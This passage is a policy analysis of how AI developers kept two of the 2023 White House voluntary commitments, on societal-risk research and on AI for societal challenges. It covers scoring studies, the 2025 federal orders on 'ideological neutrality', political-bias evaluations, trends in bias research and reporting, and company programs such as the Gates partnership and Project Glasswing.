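A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did something and didn't publish it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could keep pledges 7 and 8 in full and still score zero. The researchers defended their approach by arguing that the companies had made their promises publicly and had spoken in favor of transparency. They also thought that most companies could reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

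This defense works better for pledge 8 than for some of the other commitments. A company has good reason to keep secret how it guards its model weights, but much less reason to hide a climate project or a training course. The researchers made roughly this point about research on society's challenges, though they allowed that commercial interests could limit disclosure. Trust and safety teams are a harder case, because publishing exactly what a team can detect would also inform people who want to evade it.

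Other choices raised the scores. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company was also doing something that worked against it, because the White House had specified so little and they wanted a consistent minimum standard. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also excluded news reports, so a company could not have lost a point for a well-documented cut to a safety team if its own website still described the team favorably.

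Yes-or-no scoring also hides quantity. A company earns the same point for one research paper as for a hundred, so Google's 100% on pledge 7 shows that it met four fairly easy criteria, not that it put more of its budget into societal-risk research than Anthropic, which scored 50%. The researchers accepted that such scoring can be reductive and published their reasons for every score so that others could score the evidence differently. The pledge's title says "prioritize", but no indicator could test that without figures on spending or staff.

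### Why the scores are lower than the 2024 ratings

The choice of companies is part of the explanation. The six that MIT Technology Review rated in 2024 averaged 75% on pledge 7 and 50% on pledge 8, against about 43% and 27% for the other ten. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across all the commitments and suspected that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company was already doing.

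The criteria account for the rest. On pledge 7, the six companies earned 17 of the 18 points for safety research, privacy and child protection. They lost five of the six points for trust and safety teams, the indicator that depends most on disclosure. Without that indicator, the scores are close to the "Very good" rating. Heikkilä had called pledge 7 easy to meet, and those 17 points were easy to earn.

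The two assessments differ more on pledge 8. Heikkilä counted work by paying customers such as Pfizer and Gilead. The other assessment excluded commercial work, and two of its six companies, Amazon and Anthropic, failed on research and development. All six scored zero on citizens' understanding. Heikkilä's examples were all about science, the environment and medicine, and her rating might have been lower if she had scored that duty too.

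Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings "largely agree" with Heikkilä's and differ mainly in depth and detail. That is reasonable for pledge 7, but on pledge 8 they gave the same companies 50%, using five more months of evidence, which is hard to reconcile with her "Very good". Neither result shows whether the companies kept the pledge, because Heikkilä judged whether they had done impressive things, and the researchers checked whether public documents met conditions the companies had never agreed to.

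### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments. They want the wording to be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable. For pledge 7, this would have meant deciding in 2023 what counts as empowering a team or advancing privacy. The researchers had to decide that themselves two years later.

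They also want commitments tailored to each company or to its role in producing AI. They cite as a model the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms.

Their last recommendation is to let the public check the results. They suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it had done for each commitment, and they praised Anthropic's web page tracking its promises as a step in that direction. The report should also show whether the commitment changed the company's behavior. That would address the doubt Bommasani raised in 2024, although only the company knows what it had already planned to do. A record of its spending and staffing on the day it signed would give outsiders a baseline for the report.

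## What became of the two pledges in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The order had directed federal standards officials to advise companies on finding and correcting flaws such as bias. Pledges 7 and 8 did not depend on the order and remained in effect, although the officials who had negotiated them had left. The first seven companies had signed three months before Biden issued the order, and the signatories intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

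By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed they were missing from the company's Transparency Hub, formerly called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing promises included research on bias and discrimination. Later commitments against image-based sexual abuse remained. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it still followed the White House commitments.

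Anthropic has since rebuilt the page, which Wang and colleagues had praised for tracking the company's promises. In the version of July 23, 2026, most topics end with a note of the commitments they relate to. The notes cite a G7 code of conduct, promises from summits in Seoul and New Delhi, and several narrower agreements. The only White House commitments they cite are the ones on image-based sexual abuse. The company still lists research on discriminatory outputs and a long series of public-benefit programs, but it ties both to the G7 code and a business pledge from Seoul. This is not a withdrawal from the White House pledges, but it means that anyone checking pledge 7 has to work out which activities belong to it.

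People of Color in Tech reported that other technology companies also said after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed, although several removed language on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from their websites. Meanwhile, new regulation addresses other AI risks. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not discrimination or privacy.

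### From discrimination to political neutrality

Soon after revoking Biden's order, Trump told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias". He went further on July 23, 2025, with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order allowing agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking requires accuracy and candor about uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". As one example of ideological bias, Trump cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images.

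The word "bias" had changed meaning in federal policy. Pledge 7 mainly concerned AI that treats people worse because of who they are, while the 2025 order mostly concerns AI that slants its answers toward a political view. The two overlap, because Trump's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex. That definition would presumably cover Claude 2.0's preference for women and non-white people, which Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023, and correcting that preference would suit both administrations. But the definition also includes building concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism into a model, and many researchers use those concepts to explain discrimination. The order does not ban such research or govern models sold to private customers, but a company hoping for federal contracts could still see a reason to talk about the research less.

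Companies did talk more about political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model graded each answer from 0 (best) to 1, looking for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose scores were already low, at worst 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Strongly charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones. Applying the method to a sample of real conversations, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

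A month later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair taking opposing sides of a contested topic, such as Democratic and Republican health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

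The ranking is less reliable than the method because Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledged that such instructions can change the results appreciably. Using a Claude model as the grader seems to have mattered less. GPT-5, grading the same answers, agreed with it 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for the company's newer models, which left little room for improvement on this test.

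Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, before the order. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, presented the November test in the context of the administration's campaign and an accusation by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that Anthropic pushed liberal ideology. Fortune, which published the article, corrected its account of the timing to reflect the earlier start.

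Research on political bias can count toward pledge 7, since "societal risks" is a broad phrase, but it doesn't replace research on discrimination. Unlike the questions that Tamkin and colleagues used, most of the paired requests involve no person whom the model could treat unfairly. A model could score 95% and still favor one job applicant over another. Anthropic still tests for something closer to discrimination. In a 2026 report on one of its models, it gives results for both political bias and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes.

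### Whether companies study bias less

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) concluded that ethics and bias research now gets attention only from academics. Company research was increasingly about alignment (making models behave as people intend) and testing models before release. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six US universities or at five AI developers covered by the pledges signed in July 2023 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They used keyword searches and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model then sorted into eight categories by title and abstract. To avoid overcounting large collaborations, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

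The shift toward those two subjects is well supported, but "only" is too strong. The charts leave out any category in which an institution had fewer than ten papers, so a small amount of bias research would not appear. Each paper could also have just one category, so a study that measures discrimination might well have been counted under testing, much as several papers on flattery by models were counted under alignment. Some of the companies were also publishing less on every subject. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in publications at Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping more research to itself for competitive reasons.

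A second count in the same study is more relevant to where discrimination would do damage. The titles or abstracts of only about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned risky uses or effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Adjusted for authorship, the company totals were nine papers on medical settings and five on a group of subjects that included hiring, recruiting and advertising. Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk. The July 2025 order can't be the cause, since their data end four months earlier.

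Across the whole field, research on bias has not declined. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) covers 692 papers on AI bias, including 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. Google contributed the most to the papers on general fairness methods, with 18.6% of contributions across all authors. Among first authors, who usually lead the work, Google's share was 9.6%, and Carnegie Mellon University had the largest share. Company researchers have therefore contributed a good deal to bias research, mostly in supporting roles. But the paper does not break down Google's share by year, so it may have fallen since 2023.

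The companies' own model reports contain less about bias than they used to. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers published when they released 186 models. It scored the detail on seven subjects from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described well enough to understand in context). The table combines the paper's quarterly averages into yearly ones, weighted by the number of models.

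| Year of release | Models | Bias | Privacy | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Reporting on bias fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, again before the change of administration. It varied widely within 2025, from 0.32 in the second quarter to 1.09 in the third, when the sample had only 11 models. Many developers in the sample never signed the White House commitments, and a changing mix of developers could by itself lower the average. But Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same company and found declines at Google, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's reports on its OPT model and first two Llama models covered bias well, while its latest release mentioned bias only vaguely.

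The researchers also interviewed ten people at model developers in September 2025. One, at a for-profit developer, said bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is one anonymous account, but it is direct evidence that political pressure affected how at least one developer treated bias. The scores measure reporting rather than research, so they bear more on the commitment to public reports than on pledge 7.

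Developers never reported much on privacy, so reporting had little room to fall. Google averaged 1.27, the highest of the 16 developers compared, against 0.47 for OpenAI and 0.11 for Anthropic. Reuel and colleagues attributed the low scores partly to a lack of reliable methods. Google also has a commercial reason to do better on privacy, and such an obvious one seldom exists for research on discrimination. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published a noticeable amount on privacy and security, and linked this to its need to sell secure cloud services.

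Pledge 7 also promises to empower trust and safety teams, but the evidence on that is indirect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, most of them based on interviews. It found that awareness of fairness, privacy and safety had grown and that companies had made the work more professional and routine, but that the people doing it often still lacked training and support from their organizations. The review covers far more than the signatories and includes no figures on budgets, so it can't show whether any particular team gained or lost power. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which suggests that at least one signatory still pays for research of this kind.

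### Programs and results under pledge 8

Anthropic earned 0% on pledge 8 in the scoring by Wang and colleagues, but it now has several programs to cite. Its page includes a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, which will provide grants, Claude credits and technical support over four years for health, science, education and economic mobility. An initial $150 million will pay for Claude Corps, a program to train 1,000 people early in their careers and place them with nonprofits for a year. The company also works with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute on AI agents for biologists. These programs go beyond funding and do not depend on a sale, so they would probably have earned the research and development point that Anthropic missed.

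However, these sums are announced future contributions and do not measure results. Anthropic does not say how much of the Gates figure is cash, credits or staff time, and a company can value credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what they cost to supply. The page also lists ordinary products under public benefit, including Claude for Life Sciences, which connects the model to laboratory software, and Claude for Small Business, which helps with payroll and invoices. Both may be useful, but the listing alone does not make them contributions to a great challenge.

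Project Glasswing is the 2026 program that most clearly matches a challenge named in pledge 8, cyber defense. Through it, Anthropic lets partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software can use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Because Mythos is a general-purpose frontier model, the project counts even under the strict reading that excludes AlphaFold.

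It is less clear how much this access has helped defenders. Anthropic's page gives the number of organizations but not the number of flaws they found and repaired. Searching for flaws can also help attackers, and Anthropic counts it among the high-risk activities that its safeguards restrict. The company would therefore have had good reason to give defenders access even if it had never signed pledge 8.

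The Gates partnership is meant to speed up research on vaccines and therapies for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. This is the closest match to the pledge's words about cancer prevention, but any benefit to patients is likely to be years away. Anthropic says less about climate. It mentions customers who use Claude for environmental sustainability and a contribution to Carnegie Mellon University for research on AI and energy, but doesn't say what either has achieved.

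More figures are available for the education programs. Anthropic and Teach For All, a network of education nonprofits, offer AI tools and training to more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries. A partnership with CodePath gives more than 20,000 computer science students access to Claude. These figures measure reach but do not measure what anyone learned. The programs do address the duty to train students and workers, but the duty to help citizens understand AI remains harder to meet. Anthropic's AI Fluency course, open to people everywhere, teaches them to work with AI effectively, ethically and safely, which is not quite the same as explaining its nature, limits and effects on society.

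### The companies' own energy use

A company that claims to help the climate should say how much energy its models use, but few do so in any detail. In the comparison by Reuel and colleagues, Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 for reporting on environmental impact and Google 1.13, while OpenAI averaged 0.29 and Anthropic zero. The average for all developers had dropped to 0.23 by 2025. The scores cover reporting on individual models, not a company's total emissions. But without figures for a model, outsiders can't compare the emissions it caused with any it helped to avoid.

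Measurement is part of the difficulty. One interviewee said the environmental effect of a given amount of computing depends on where the data center is, and that some providers will not disclose its location. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". The earlier scores support the second explanation, because developers reported far more in 2022 even though their methods were no better.

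Anthropic has made a different promise about energy. It said it would cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers, pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, and work on bringing new power generation online. Consumers and regulators could check parts of this, such as who paid for an upgrade. But the promise is about electricity bills, so a company could keep it in full while its emissions rose.

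### Whether newer federal terms are easier to check

The Trump administration has its own voluntary education program, the Pledge to America's Youth. Anthropic says that, as part of this program, it is investing in AI cybersecurity education for schoolchildren and teachers, but it gives no amount, number of students or date. This claim is no easier to check than Anthropic's evidence for the education duty in pledge 8.

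The rules on political neutrality are much firmer, because they work through contracts. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11, the White House budget office told agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary document on the model, system or data;
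- resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the July order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Pledges 7 and 8 have no comparable deadline, penalty or expiry date.

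An agency can also ask a vendor for the results and method of its bias tests. The memo's example is paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. A vendor could also submit a discrimination test, but it is not required to run one.

Most of what an agency can readily check is paperwork. A general email inbox satisfies the reporting requirement, and the vendor runs the bias tests itself. Merve Hickok, one of the two outside reviewers of the companies' first-year evidence, criticized this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Agencies have also taken time to put the memo into practice. The Department of Energy's letter instructing its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*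 (2026), is dated May 8, two months after the deadline.

The principles behind the paperwork are hardly more precise than pledge 7. They require models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", but the budget office set no score that a model has to reach. An official can easily see that a vendor has left out a document, but would struggle to prove that a model gave objectivity too low a priority.
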